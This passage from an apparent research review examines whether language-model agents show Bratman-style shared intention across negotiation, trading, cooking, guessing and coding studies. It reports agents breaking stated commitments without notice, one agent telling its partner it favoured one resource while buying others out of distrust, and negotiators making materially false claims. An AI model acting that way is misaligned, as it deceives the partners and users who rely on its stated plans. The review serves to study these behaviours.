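The judges found abandoned agreements in 492 of the 2,880 rounds, or 17.1 per cent. The label applies when an agent says publicly what it will do, then does something materially different without announcing the change. The partner need not have agreed to anything, and even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts as a commitment, so some of the 492 rounds involve only a hint that the agent didn't follow. The label also does not distinguish an agent that changed its mind without telling its partner from one that never connected its order with what it had said.

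The simplest explanation is lost memory. In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and ordered exactly that. The proposer then worked out its order afresh and bought 2 stone and 10 wood, which made the round void. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia" and say that the agent's private reasoning did not refer to the agreement. But in that reasoning the agent assumed that its partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it had at least a vague idea of the conversation. If the agent did forget the agreement, it failed to use the record of the round, which was still in its context.

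The researchers prefer a more specific explanation, which they call a failure of referential binding. When an agent says it will take 8 wood, its later order should be tied to that number. They suggest that models do not reliably connect the two when they have to track several resources, two agents and a series of proposals. This fits the case well, because the agent remembered its own 2 stone but lost track of the 2 wood it had promised to leave. The researchers did not examine the models' internal computation, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

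Private gain could also explain this case. With 8 wood, the agent could run its best project once and earn 9, but with 10 it could run it twice and earn 18, provided that its partner bought no wood. At that point it was reasoning about maximising its own runs "if supply allows it". In another game, an agent wrote in its private notes that its partner had lied to it and couldn't be trusted. It then told the partner that it was leaning toward fiber, but bought 9 silicon and 3 quantum. This looks much more like deception, or at least retaliation, than forgetting.

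Private gain does not fully explain why agents broke agreements, because they often gained nothing by it. Abandonment was most common in void rounds, where the judges found it in 41.7 per cent of cases, compared with 7.4 per cent of rounds with the best joint result. About 190 of the 492 rounds labelled as abandonment were void, so both agents got nothing in nearly two-fifths of them. Some agents may have gambled and lost, but others made plans that could not have worked. One had agreed to take 6 stone and leave 4, then announced that it would take all 10 and that its partner could have "the remaining stone". The partner had already submitted its order for 4. The agent was plainly seeking a larger reward, but it was also confused about the arithmetic.

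Khatua and colleagues found broken promises among programming agents too, although both agents had instructions to avoid merge conflicts and neither had an obvious reward for breaking its word. Defection therefore can't explain every abandoned commitment, but it may explain many of those in a game that rewards each agent separately. The experiment with visible projects does not help us choose between defection and a failure of binding, because knowing a partner's needs would not fix a failure of binding and might even help a defector see what it can safely take.

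The explanations have different consequences for Bratman's theory. An agent that defects for private gain has a working plan, but the plan is not aimed at J. The agent was not instructed to aim at J, so its defection does not show that it would betray a partner with whom it shared an end. An agent whose agreement has no effect on its order would fail before the question of mutual responsiveness arises, because on the functional reading a plan that stays in the context and guides nothing is not an intention, whether shared or private. To separate these cases, an experimenter would need to vary what an agent gains by breaking its word, ideally while the agents share an end.

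### How well agents read a partner

The Stanford game scores what agents do with information, but it measures only indirectly what they believe about each other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, measured those beliefs in 160 negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract. In each negotiation, each side had a private table dividing 100 points among five issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue.

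The agents reached a deal 96.2 per cent of the time, but 76.6 per cent of those deals missed the best outcome on the shared issue. Choosing at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have missed it about as often. Conflict of interest doesn't explain this failure, since each agent would have gained by finding out that the other agreed. Permission to mislead explains little of it. Agents told to be honest about their priorities wasted 19.5 per cent of the available joint value, while agents free to misrepresent them wasted 21.6 per cent.

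Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and asked a model what each negotiator cared about most. A model in the position of the negotiator's partner answered correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Next, they gave the transcripts to an uninvolved reader with its own points table and changed only that table. The reader named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6 per cent of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6 per cent of the time when they were reversed. Since the transcripts were identical in both cases, the reader must have been projecting its own preferences onto the negotiator.

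Projection, in which an agent assumes that its partner's priorities are like its own, would interfere with mutual responsiveness at the start, because the agent would adjust to a plan that its partner does not have. The agent may also appear to understand its partner very well when their priorities happen to be similar, as they often would be for two copies of a model with similar instructions.

In a further test, the model had to say what the partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. It matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, even though such beliefs were correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than the thinking behind it. But a single model answered all the questions for both sides, so it may have predicted the partner's answers well partly because they were its own answers to the same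 transcript.

The accuracy of beliefs about the partner also had little connection with results. Pairs with more accurate beliefs got the best outcome on the shared issue in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent for pairs with less accurate beliefs, but the two groups wasted almost the same amount of joint value overall.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar gap when they told agents what their partner wanted. A buyer and a seller, both running Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the warranty and the delivery date. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Informed agents stated these priorities accurately in their reasoning, often well before the deal closed, but this did not help them bargain. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's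 score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is the buyer's ideal deal. The seller's score did not improve; it fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

Sellers tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return, while buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. The final price depended far more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much either cared about price. This resembles the early anchoring in the Stanford game.

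Cosentino and colleagues treat these results as a failure of strategy, which is fair for a negotiation, but the results look better as evidence of mutual responsiveness. The sellers had learned what their partners wanted and revised their offers accordingly. When both sides had the list, their combined score rose slightly and their deals came closer to the point where neither could gain without the other losing. Bratman's condition requires both agents to adjust, though it doesn't require them to get something in return for each concession, and here the seller did most of the adjusting. Language models also tend to be accommodating, so the sellers' behaviour may reflect a general habit rather than concern for a joint outcome.

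A template that made agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return did not help. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. In one transcript, both agents proposed sensible exchanges that did not fit together, and each stated its own revision without combining it with the other's.

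*PieArena* (2026) describes a harness for negotiating agents in which one module tracks what the partner seems to want and another uses this to revise the agent's goals for the round. The design draws on psychological research into shared intentionality, but a negotiator could use both modules entirely for its own benefit.

### When the agents share a reward

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, gave every agent the same reward, so their tasks pass the common-end check. In the simplest task, two agents choose a menu. Each sees only part of the information about the ingredients and the guests' tastes, and they talk until they accept a proposal, for up to six rounds. A second version describes the tastes in ordinary language and leaves some out. In a third task, a leader and two workers divide up jobs. Only the leader can make the final decision,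 so this task doesn't fit the small groups without authority that Bratman had in mind.

Wang and colleagues compared these groups with a single agent that received all the information and decided in one step. For the division of jobs, they also tested groups in which every member had all the information. The table gives the average reward without software tools, as a percentage of the maximum. A plan that broke a constraint, such as by using unavailable ingredients, scored zero.

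| Model | Menu from figures: pair / single | Menu from descriptions: pair / single | Jobs: group / single / fully informed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 / 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 / 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 / 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 / 55 |

The stronger models could pool figures almost perfectly when they shared a reward. They did worse with descriptions, which are harder to pass on accurately. GPT-4.1-mini could plan a menu alone but not with a partner, so even a shared goal is little help to agents that cannot communicate the relevant facts.

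With all four models, fully informed groups did better than both the ordinary groups and the single agent. Wang and colleagues attribute the fully informed groups' lead over the single agent to the discussion, which let agents notice and correct errors. This would be the right kind of responsiveness, because an agent that corrects a partner's proposal for the sake of a shared reward is adjusting plans with an eye to J. But the groups also had several rounds to think, while the single agent had one. A fairer comparison would let the single agent review its own plan just as often.

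Full information thus helped agents with a shared reward find better joint plans, but it did not make the best joint result more common in the Stanford game. The shared reward may explain the difference, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure. Agents with a shared reward could also ignore good advice. When GPT-5.1 had a solver to divide the jobs, the solver's last suggestion was worth 97 per cent of the maximum on average, but the final plan never matched it exactly and was worth only 76 per cent. The agents had no private gain at stake, so failing to follow a good plan is not in itself a sign of selfishness.

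These tasks cannot show whether agents with a common goal keep their agreements, because the accepted proposal is the final result. In the Stanford game, each agent had to place its own order after talks ended, and many agreements broke down at that point.

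## Mutual responsiveness in action: adjusting while the work is under way

In the Stanford game, an agent could not change its order once it had seen its partner's. Many joint activities allow such adjustments, because people can see or hear each other as they work. Suppose two singers agree at rehearsal to slow down in the last verse of a duet. They can discuss and revise that plan until the concert starts. During the concert, one of them runs short of breath and drops a note early. The other has no time to discuss it, so she adjusts to her partner by coming in sooner to cover the gap. This is mutual responsiveness in action, which Bratman requires in addition to responsiveness in planning.

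### The unhelpful singers

Bratman gives the example of two duet singers who fit their notes to each other's but would not help each other if one faltered. He argued in 1992 that they sing together intentionally, but that their singing is not a shared cooperative activity because they are not committed to supporting each other.

A good performance contains many small adjustments, so an observer can look for responsiveness even when nothing goes wrong. Support is visible only when somebody is in trouble, and it may mean stepping outside one's own part, such as by whispering a forgotten line. A test in which no partner falters can't tell a supportive agent from an unhelpful singer. An agent can also be helpful without being responsive, like a model that answered every request in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues without following what anyone else was doing.

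### Following the partner or following the work

Suppose Ann paints whichever stretch of wall is still bare, moving along as Ben covers more of it. She is adjusting to the results of Ben's work, but she would do the same if a machine had put the paint there. She is responding to Ben himself when she does something that makes sense only because of what he is doing, such as steadying the ladder as he starts to climb.

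Software agents often observe only the current state of the work, such as a file, a kitchen or a game, and a sensible response to that state can look like a response to a partner. A test of responsiveness in action therefore has to establish what the agent could observe, as well as check for a common end.

### Guessing towards a hidden total

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of agents that could not talk to one another. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. Otherwise, all the agents were told whether the total was too high or too low. Each agent could look back at its own guesses and the feedback, but it did not know the others' guesses or how many others there were. The instructions gave every agent the goal of helping its group reach the target,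 so the game passes the common-end check.

The obvious strategy, guessing the middle of the remaining range and halving the range after each round, works for one player but can leave a group stuck. Suppose ten agents have to reach 123. If they all guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if they all guess 13, it is 130, which is too high. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so agents that keep making the same guess as each other will alternate between too low and too high forever. They can succeed if seven guess 12 and three guess 13, but that requires some agents to respond differently from others to the same feedback.

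Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents under each of three prompts:

- Plain: the rules, the agent's own history, and advice to guess the midpoint and follow the feedback.
- Persona: the same text, preceded by a description of an invented person, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- Reasoning about others: a persona, plus an instruction to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them.

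The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is now well behind the frontier.

### What synergy measures

Riedl used measures from information theory to test whether a group was more than ten separate guessers. Suppose, for example, that a staircase light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when the switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you work out whether the light is on, but knowing both lets you work it out for certain. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. If both switches always matched the light, knowing either would be enough, and their information would be redundant.

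In Riedl's main measure, two agents' guesses in one round take the place of the switches, and the same two agents' guesses in the next round take the place of the light. The measure divides the information that the present gives about the future into four parts:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Another measure compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the agents' separate guesses predict it. A third measure is how much any three agents' guesses reveal about the group's next error, which Riedl treats as a sign that the agents' behaviour is tied to the goal.

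None of this requires an agent to think about its partners. The staircase switches also have synergy, and Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy. Agents' guesses could also move together because they share feedback, without any mutual adjustment. Riedl therefore compared the real groups with shuffled data and with simulated agents that only halved the range.

### What the groups did

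The three prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups reached the target, but they changed how the agents behaved. Agents given personas differed from one another more consistently, and the instruction to reason about other agents increased these differences. Only groups given that instruction scored above zero on the measure that uses three agents.

The evidence for synergy is less consistent. On the main measure, 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of groups reasoning about others showed synergy when tested individually. On the measure that uses the group's error, about 3.5 per cent did, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, although tests that pooled all the groups were highly significant. When Riedl sorted the guesses more finely and compared the groups with the simulated agents, only the groups told to reason about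 others still showed synergy. When he instead removed trends over time from the same data, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the groups reasoning about others did not. Riedl attributes this to a weakness of the simpler comparison. He may be right, but the result depends on the choice of baseline and needs to be replicated.

Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result as a sign that coordination requires a balance between shared direction and different roles. The example of 123 makes this plausible, since the agents need to aim at the same total but also differ from one another. However, the prompt meant to produce this balance did not clearly help the groups win. Riedl also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other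 models, all now old, and the table shows how many groups reached the target.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came with the personas. Thinking about the other agents added little, and in Qwen3 it may have done harm. Qwen3's agents tended to reason in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory because 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Some never considered that the other guesses had changed. Others considered it but chose to treat their partners as constant to keep the problem manageable.

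These agents could not follow what any particular partner did, because they saw only its effect on a total. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that if someone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". It was complementing imagined partners, as instructed. The agent had the purpose that Bratman's account requires, but there was little mutual adjustment.

### People at the same game

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared models with human groups of 2 to 17 players from an earlier experiment. The models were again older ones: DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In half of the games, the players learned the exact size of the group's error.

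In groups of two or three, people needed 4.3 rounds on average when they were told the exact error and 9.3 when they were told only "too high" or "too low". The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, needed 5.0 and 6.7, and several others did worse with the exact error than without it. The models were not simply bad at the game, because all of them were faster than people in small groups without the exact error.

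Human and model players differed in how much they changed their guesses. If a total was 30 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 23 and model groups by about 42. An agent that corrects most of the error itself has not allowed for its partners being about to do the same. People also became less likely to change their guesses as the group got closer to the target, while models kept changing theirs. In the largest human groups, 19 per cent of players kept one number for a whole game with exact feedback, which no model agent ever did.

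A player who keeps the same guess makes the total easier for the others to steer. This could be a subtle form of responsiveness, in which the player helps by leaving the adjusting to others. But a player who has lost interest also keeps the same guess, and we can't distinguish the two from the guesses alone.

### Asking and answering in a kitchen

In a cooking game, agents can see more of what their partners do. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places two agents in separate halves of a simulated kitchen, joined only by a counter. One agent has the ingredients, a chopping board and a blender, while the other has the pot and the oven and delivers the dish. Only one knows the recipe, and neither can finish an order alone.

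Sun and colleagues score initiating, which is asking the partner for the right action at the right time, separately from responding, which is carrying out the right action when asked. A request or response counts as correct if it moves the partner or the agent further along one of the action sequences that would complete the order. Most of the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, responded better than they initiated.

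Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill at following instructions, and the game's format supports that explanation. A request has to name the exact actions, such as picking up an apple from the dispenser and putting it on the counter. An agent can carry these out without following its partner's progress or caring whether the meal gets made, so a high responding score is weak evidence of mutual responsiveness. Initiating is stronger evidence, because the agent has to work out what it needs and what its partner can supply. But the game reports both agents' positions and the state of all the equipment at every step, so an agent could do even this by monitoring the kitchen.

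The models' scores fell as the work went on. GPT-4o, the strongest of them, completed 94 per cent of the simplest orders and 4 per cent of the most complex, while ten human players were nearly perfect at every level. In a closer test of four models, all did well on the first exchange in a recipe and worse on later ones. When Sun and colleagues moved the later actions to the start, models did much better on them, so those actions were not harder in themselves. The models could cooperate for a step but lost track of where they were in a sequence.

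### Acting at the same moment

The kitchen orders let one agent wait for the other. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, also tested whether agents could act simultaneously. Their benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, build, trade and fight. In handover tasks, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short window. In synchronous tasks, the agents must act on one target in the same time step.

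Tessera and colleagues ran 13 models, each in teams of copies of itself. They scored coordination tasks and ordinary tasks separately, as percentages of the maximum reward. The table shows some of the results at the hardest setting.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
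| Average of 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the second-best model at ordinary tasks but fell behind much smaller models when it had to coordinate. The human result comes from one session of only 455 steps out of a possible 10,000, so people would probably score well above Gemini given as many steps. Handovers were easier than synchronous tasks. On synchronous tasks that gave no reward unless the agents acted jointly, Gemini earned 18 per cent of the available reward and no other model earned more than 9 per cent.

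Removing the message channel had the largest effect of any change Tessera and colleagues made. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8 per cent, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. About 36 per cent of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22 per cent of Gemma's. Gemini also kept schedules in its private notes, such as a plan to give wood to a particular teammate at turn 11.

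This is better evidence than the kitchen provides that agents use information about their partners. To strike a rock in the same step as a teammate, an agent has to know what the teammate is about to do, which it can't learn by looking at the rock. But the agents got much of this information from announcements, so the result combines responsiveness to plans with responsiveness to conduct. The game also helps considerably by marking which targets need several agents and counting down the time left for a handover. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.7 per cent on coordination when it received the rules of the underlying game but not these cues or the rules for joint tasks.

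ALEM also offers a rough measure of mutual support, because an agent can revive a teammate who has gone down. Gemini's agents did this an average of 6.9 times per evaluation and GPT-5.4's 3.4 times, although GPT-5.4's agents traded more. The lower revival count makes GPT-5.4 look a little like an unhelpful singer. But the counts don't adjust for how often a teammate needed reviving, so GPT-5.4's agents may just have had fewer occasions to help.

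The agents' purpose is also uncertain. By default, each agent in ALEM earns its own reward, and only agents that take part in a joint task receive the bonus for it. An agent might therefore arrive at the rock on time just to get its own share.

### Copies and strangers

People can sing with someone they have never met, but an agent that coordinates only with copies of itself may just share their habits. Similarity could therefore explain much of what teams of copies do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners in nine small games, all with a shared reward.

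In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which leaves them with 5 if Bob answers correctly. She can also switch a light on or off for free, but the two have never agreed what the light means. If Bob has to guess its meaning, he will be right half the time and they will average zero points. Either player can also end the game, which earns the pair a point or less. Alice should therefore remove the wall when she plays with a stranger.

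Many leading models used the light as a signal. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then decided that a light naturally meant a cat. But GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it naturally meant a dog. Gemini made the same choice every time, so it did well with copies of itself. Some other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information.

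Apart from Gemini, models did not generally coordinate well with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games. In the animal game, coordination got worse when models were told that their partner was an identical copy. With this information, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light. The models seemed to expect a copy to share their idea of what was natural, although that idea was not stable. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, had found the safe solution with the original instructions, but they also became less reliable when told about the copy. Results for newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often when they reason for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2.

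Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the games. These programs scored much better when a model had written one program for both players than when they were paired with other programs. The higher scores may therefore come from having a single author rather than from the players adjusting to each other.

The animal game requires Bob to attend to Alice's conduct, because the light carries information about the animal only through her decision to switch it on. But each player acts only once, so Bob can't discover a misunderstanding and correct it. The game therefore tests an agent's first guess about a stranger, but not the later adjustments that partners make in a duet.

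Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints, allows more time to adapt. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that agents trained by trial and error scored 20 or more out of 25 with their own kind, but some scored almost nothing with others. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) interprets such a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training. Language models may have less trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams that mixed these two older models scored in between. We would expect this if skill mattered more than private conventions, but the evidence comes from a single pairing.

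In ALEM, mixing models lowered coordination. Tessera and colleagues compared each of six mixed teams with the average its three models had scored when working with copies of themselves. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did better at ordinary tasks. Unfamiliar partners may not fully explain the drop. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 per cent on coordination when Gemini played the warrior and 8.6 per cent when the agents swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. The same models averaged 11.9 per cent when working with copies, so role assignment accounted for about half of the team's apparent drop from working with unfamiliar partners.

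## Shared plans supplied by the software around the agents

Agents that have never worked together have no agreed roles or signals, but a developer can supply both in software. Researchers did this long before anyone ran teams of language models, by specifying what the members of a team must believe and intend and building programs that followed those specifications. Two of their theories, SharedPlans and joint persistent goals, overlap with much of Bratman's account and add rules for changing or abandoning a plan.

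### Intending that a partner succeed

The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and several colleagues developed SharedPlans from the 1980s onwards. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, list what agents need in order to have a shared plan:

- Each agent intends that the group do the activity.
- They mutually believe in a recipe for it, meaning a set of smaller actions that together amount to the activity. The recipe may still have gaps.
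- Some agent or subgroup has a plan for each action in the recipe.
- Each agent intends that its partners succeed in the actions they have taken on.
- If the plan is incomplete, every agent has a commitment to make the remaining decisions together.

The theory distinguishes intending to do something from intending that something happen. If Ann and Ben are cooking dinner and Ben is making a tomato salad, Ann intends to do her own part and intends that Ben succeed in his. Her second intention leads her to consider what Ben is doing and how she might help. She should avoid using up the tomatoes in her sauce, and she may offer to buy more if he runs short.

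The original version of SharedPlans did not include this commitment to a partner's success. Grosz and Kraus (1996) report that they found the gap when they tried to apply the theory to dialogue and to complex group activities. The original also assumed that every group activity broke down directly into actions by single agents, so it could not properly describe a smaller joint activity within a larger one.

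Bratman derives most of the commitment to help from the intention that they J and the ordinary norms of planning. SharedPlans lists this commitment separately, so a programmer need not rely on an agent to work it out. For Bratman, each agent intends that they J by way of the other's intention and meshing subplans, whereas in SharedPlans each simply intends that the group do the activity. Separate rules in SharedPlans limit how agents may change that intention.

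### Who may change the plan

In an example from Grosz and Hunsberger, two friends intend to make dinner together tonight but have not chosen a place. One privately settles on Martha's house and the other on Larry's. They no longer intend the same thing, and unless they agree on one place they will not make dinner together. To prevent this, Grosz and Hunsberger require the members of a group to change their group intentions only as the group decides. A majority can't change the plan unless the group has agreed to decide by majority.

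A group decision has a public part, in which the members settle the matter by some procedure, and a private part, in which each member is obliged to revise its own intentions to match. People can often settle things with a nod, but programs need an exact procedure, such as a unanimous vote or an auction. The procedure must specify what each agent may submit and when, which submissions count as a decision, and how everyone learns the result.

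This is stricter than Roth's view, on which a participant may sometimes change the plan without the others' consent. It could also be slow, because every change to the common part of a plan needs a round of messages. Delegation limits the delay, because once the group has given an agent a task, that agent alone decides how to do it. A group may also leave all its choices to a leader, provided the other members adopt what the leader chooses. SharedPlans can therefore describe teams with an orchestrator, which fall outside Bratman's theory.

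Grosz and Hunsberger claim to have resolved the dispute between Bratman and his rivals. Their model uses only ordinary individual intentions, yet it includes obligations and forbids members to change the plan alone, as Gilbert thinks it should. But they reject Gilbert's claim that people can share an intention although none of them personally intends to act on it. They accept Bratman's point that collaboration can begin without an agreement, but concentrate on cases that begin with one. So they have shown that a programmer can give agents obligations without giving them a special kind of group intention. This is useful, but a philosopher on either side could still object.

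### One change of plan, step by step

Grosz and Hunsberger also designed a program that would follow these rules. It extends an earlier design for single agents that Bratman developed with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack. In that design, an agent discards options that conflict with its existing plans, unless an option is important enough to override them.

The example is a band of musicians. One member's agent receives an email about a concert on Friday. If the musician is already playing elsewhere that night, the agent will probably discard the offer. Otherwise it chooses a decision procedure, such as unanimous consent, and writes to the others. When they have all accepted, it announces the decision, and each agent adopts the intention that the band play on Friday. The agents now have a shared plan, although nobody has arranged transport yet.

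Each agent looks for ways to fill the gap, such as borrowing a car, and checks them against its other plans before proposing them. Suppose the band decides to rent a van and have Bob drive it. Every member now intends that they travel by van with Bob driving. Bob also intends to drive, and the others intend that he be able to. He can choose the route himself, but he can't simply hand the job to Charlie, because everyone's group intention includes who drives.

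The example ends there, with a plan that has only become more complete. To see the rules handle a revision, suppose that Bob sprains his wrist on Thursday:

1. Bob's agent sees that he can't drive and proposes Charlie.
2. Charlie's agent checks that he is free to collect the van, and the others check the proposal against their own plans.
3. All of them accept, and Bob's agent announces the decision.
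4. Every agent replaces "Bob drives" with "Charlie drives" in its group intention.
5. Charlie's agent adopts the intention to drive. Bob's drops that intention and now intends that Charlie be able to drive, which may mean giving him the rental papers.

Grosz and Hunsberger specify the obligations that follow from five kinds of decision. One is the decision to form a team. The other four fill gaps in an existing plan, for example by choosing a time or assigning a task that nobody has yet. Replacing a driver is not one of the five, although the model allows for other kinds.

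The procedure helps make a revision known and get everyone to adopt it, two steps at which Ann and an AI agent could fail in responding to a partner's plan. It doesn't help anyone notice that the plan needs revising. If Bob's agent fails to connect the sprained wrist with the van, the band will keep expecting Bob to drive.

### The duty to tell

A second group of researchers concentrated on when a team may stop. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) treats drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy as a team, but not drivers in ordinary traffic, even though the latter act at the same time and coordinate by road signs.

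In this theory, the members of a team have a joint persistent goal. Each wants the team to reach the goal, and they all know this about one another. They stay committed until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that they never will, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone. A member who privately discovers any of these things may stop pursuing the goal but has to let the others know. For example, a driver in a convoy who learns that the only bridge has collapsed has to tell the other drivers, who may not have heard, while a lone driver could just turn round.

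Bratman has no separate rule of this kind, but his condition of persistence interdependence depends on something similar. For Ben's intention to end when Ann's does, Ben has to find out that hers has ended.

The computer scientist Nick Jennings tested the duty to tell in software. His paper *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* starts from an earlier program, GRATE, which coordinated agents managing an electricity network and diagnosing faults in a particle accelerator's controls. The agents cooperated well until something unexpected happened, such as new information that made a goal pointless. They then became uncoordinated because they had too little information about how joint work can go wrong.

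Jennings therefore gave agents more reasons to reconsider. They could drop an agreed plan, as well as the goal behind it, if a step's result was already available, if the agreed steps did not achieve the goal, or if somebody could not or did not carry out a step. An agent that dropped its commitment had to tell all its partners so that they could reconsider the plan, especially the parts that relied on that agent.

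He compared these agents with two other groups. One group had individual intentions but formed no explicit teams. The other formed joint intentions, but its agents abandoned their part without telling anyone when a joint action became unsustainable. The agents with a duty to tell the others worked more coherently than either group, especially when conditions were unpredictable, and the coordination took negligible extra processing.

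The comparison with the silent agents is more informative because they too began with joint intentions. The advantage over them seems to come largely from what agents did when a plan failed. But Jennings was testing his own system, and the paper gives no figures for the result. The test also used programs that followed explicit rules, and a language model given the same rule as an instruction might not follow it as reliably.

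Milind Tambe's STEAM, another program from the 1990s, combined ideas from both theories. According to Grosz and Hunsberger, STEAM agents estimated whether a message was worth sending. The same check would be useful for the coding agents in CooperBench, which sent many messages with little effect on their success rate.

### A harness for private plans

In these older programs, a rule about group intentions could directly control how an agent revised its plans. A harness has less control over a language model's reasoning, but it can add text to the context, such as a summary of a partner's requests, and restrict what the agent's tools do.

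Before each message, the "shared-intentionality harness" tested in *PieArena* has the model write notes about its partner's wishes and its own tactics. Only the agent that wrote the notes can see them, and the instructions for writing them call the partner "the opponent". Despite the harness's name, the agents have no common plan that both can read.

The harness still helped pairs find better deals. In one test, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer with several terms, and the researchers measured the two sides' combined gain compared with walking away. They ran each model 20 times with the harness and 20 times without it. The table gives the average scores for some of the models. On the same task, 23 pairs of business students averaged 0.874.

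| Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Six of the 13 models improved significantly, including the last three in the table. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did not, probably because they already had little room to improve.

If an agent knows that its partner cares about the start date, it can concede the date in return for a higher salary, and both do better. The planning instructions recommend this kind of exchange to get the highest value for one's own side. In one sample negotiation, a recruiter offered a signing bonus of $40,000 and then lowered it to $25,000. The candidate privately planned to ask for $40,000 again and settle for no less than $35,000 in that round. Its message asked for $40,000 and did not mention the $35,000 minimum.

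The harness also did not make agents consistently more honest. When different models negotiated with each other, the share of messages that a model judge found to contain materially false claims fell from 27 to 19 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose from 33 to 46 per cent for GPT-4.1. The harness seems to improve an agent's knowledge of its partner's plans without preventing it from using trickery, which an intention to mesh subplans would exclude.

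### Ten ways to run a coding team

Other software lets agents read about one another's plans. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents, four by default, build complete web applications. The ten projects came from university programming courses and included a messaging service, an online shop and a platform for live teaching. Each team worked from one document describing what the application should do. Teams had up to three rounds. After each one, an automated grader tested the application, scored it from 0 to 100 and returned a list of faults.

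Three models (DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2) attempted every project under ten sets of working rules. The table shows the average of each team's best score.

| Mode | How the team works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first | A tester writes acceptance tests before the others write code | 83.3 |
| Rotation | Agents swap roles each round and leave a note for their successor | 83.3 |
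| Feature squad | Each agent owns one part of the application, from its screens to its data | 82.5 |
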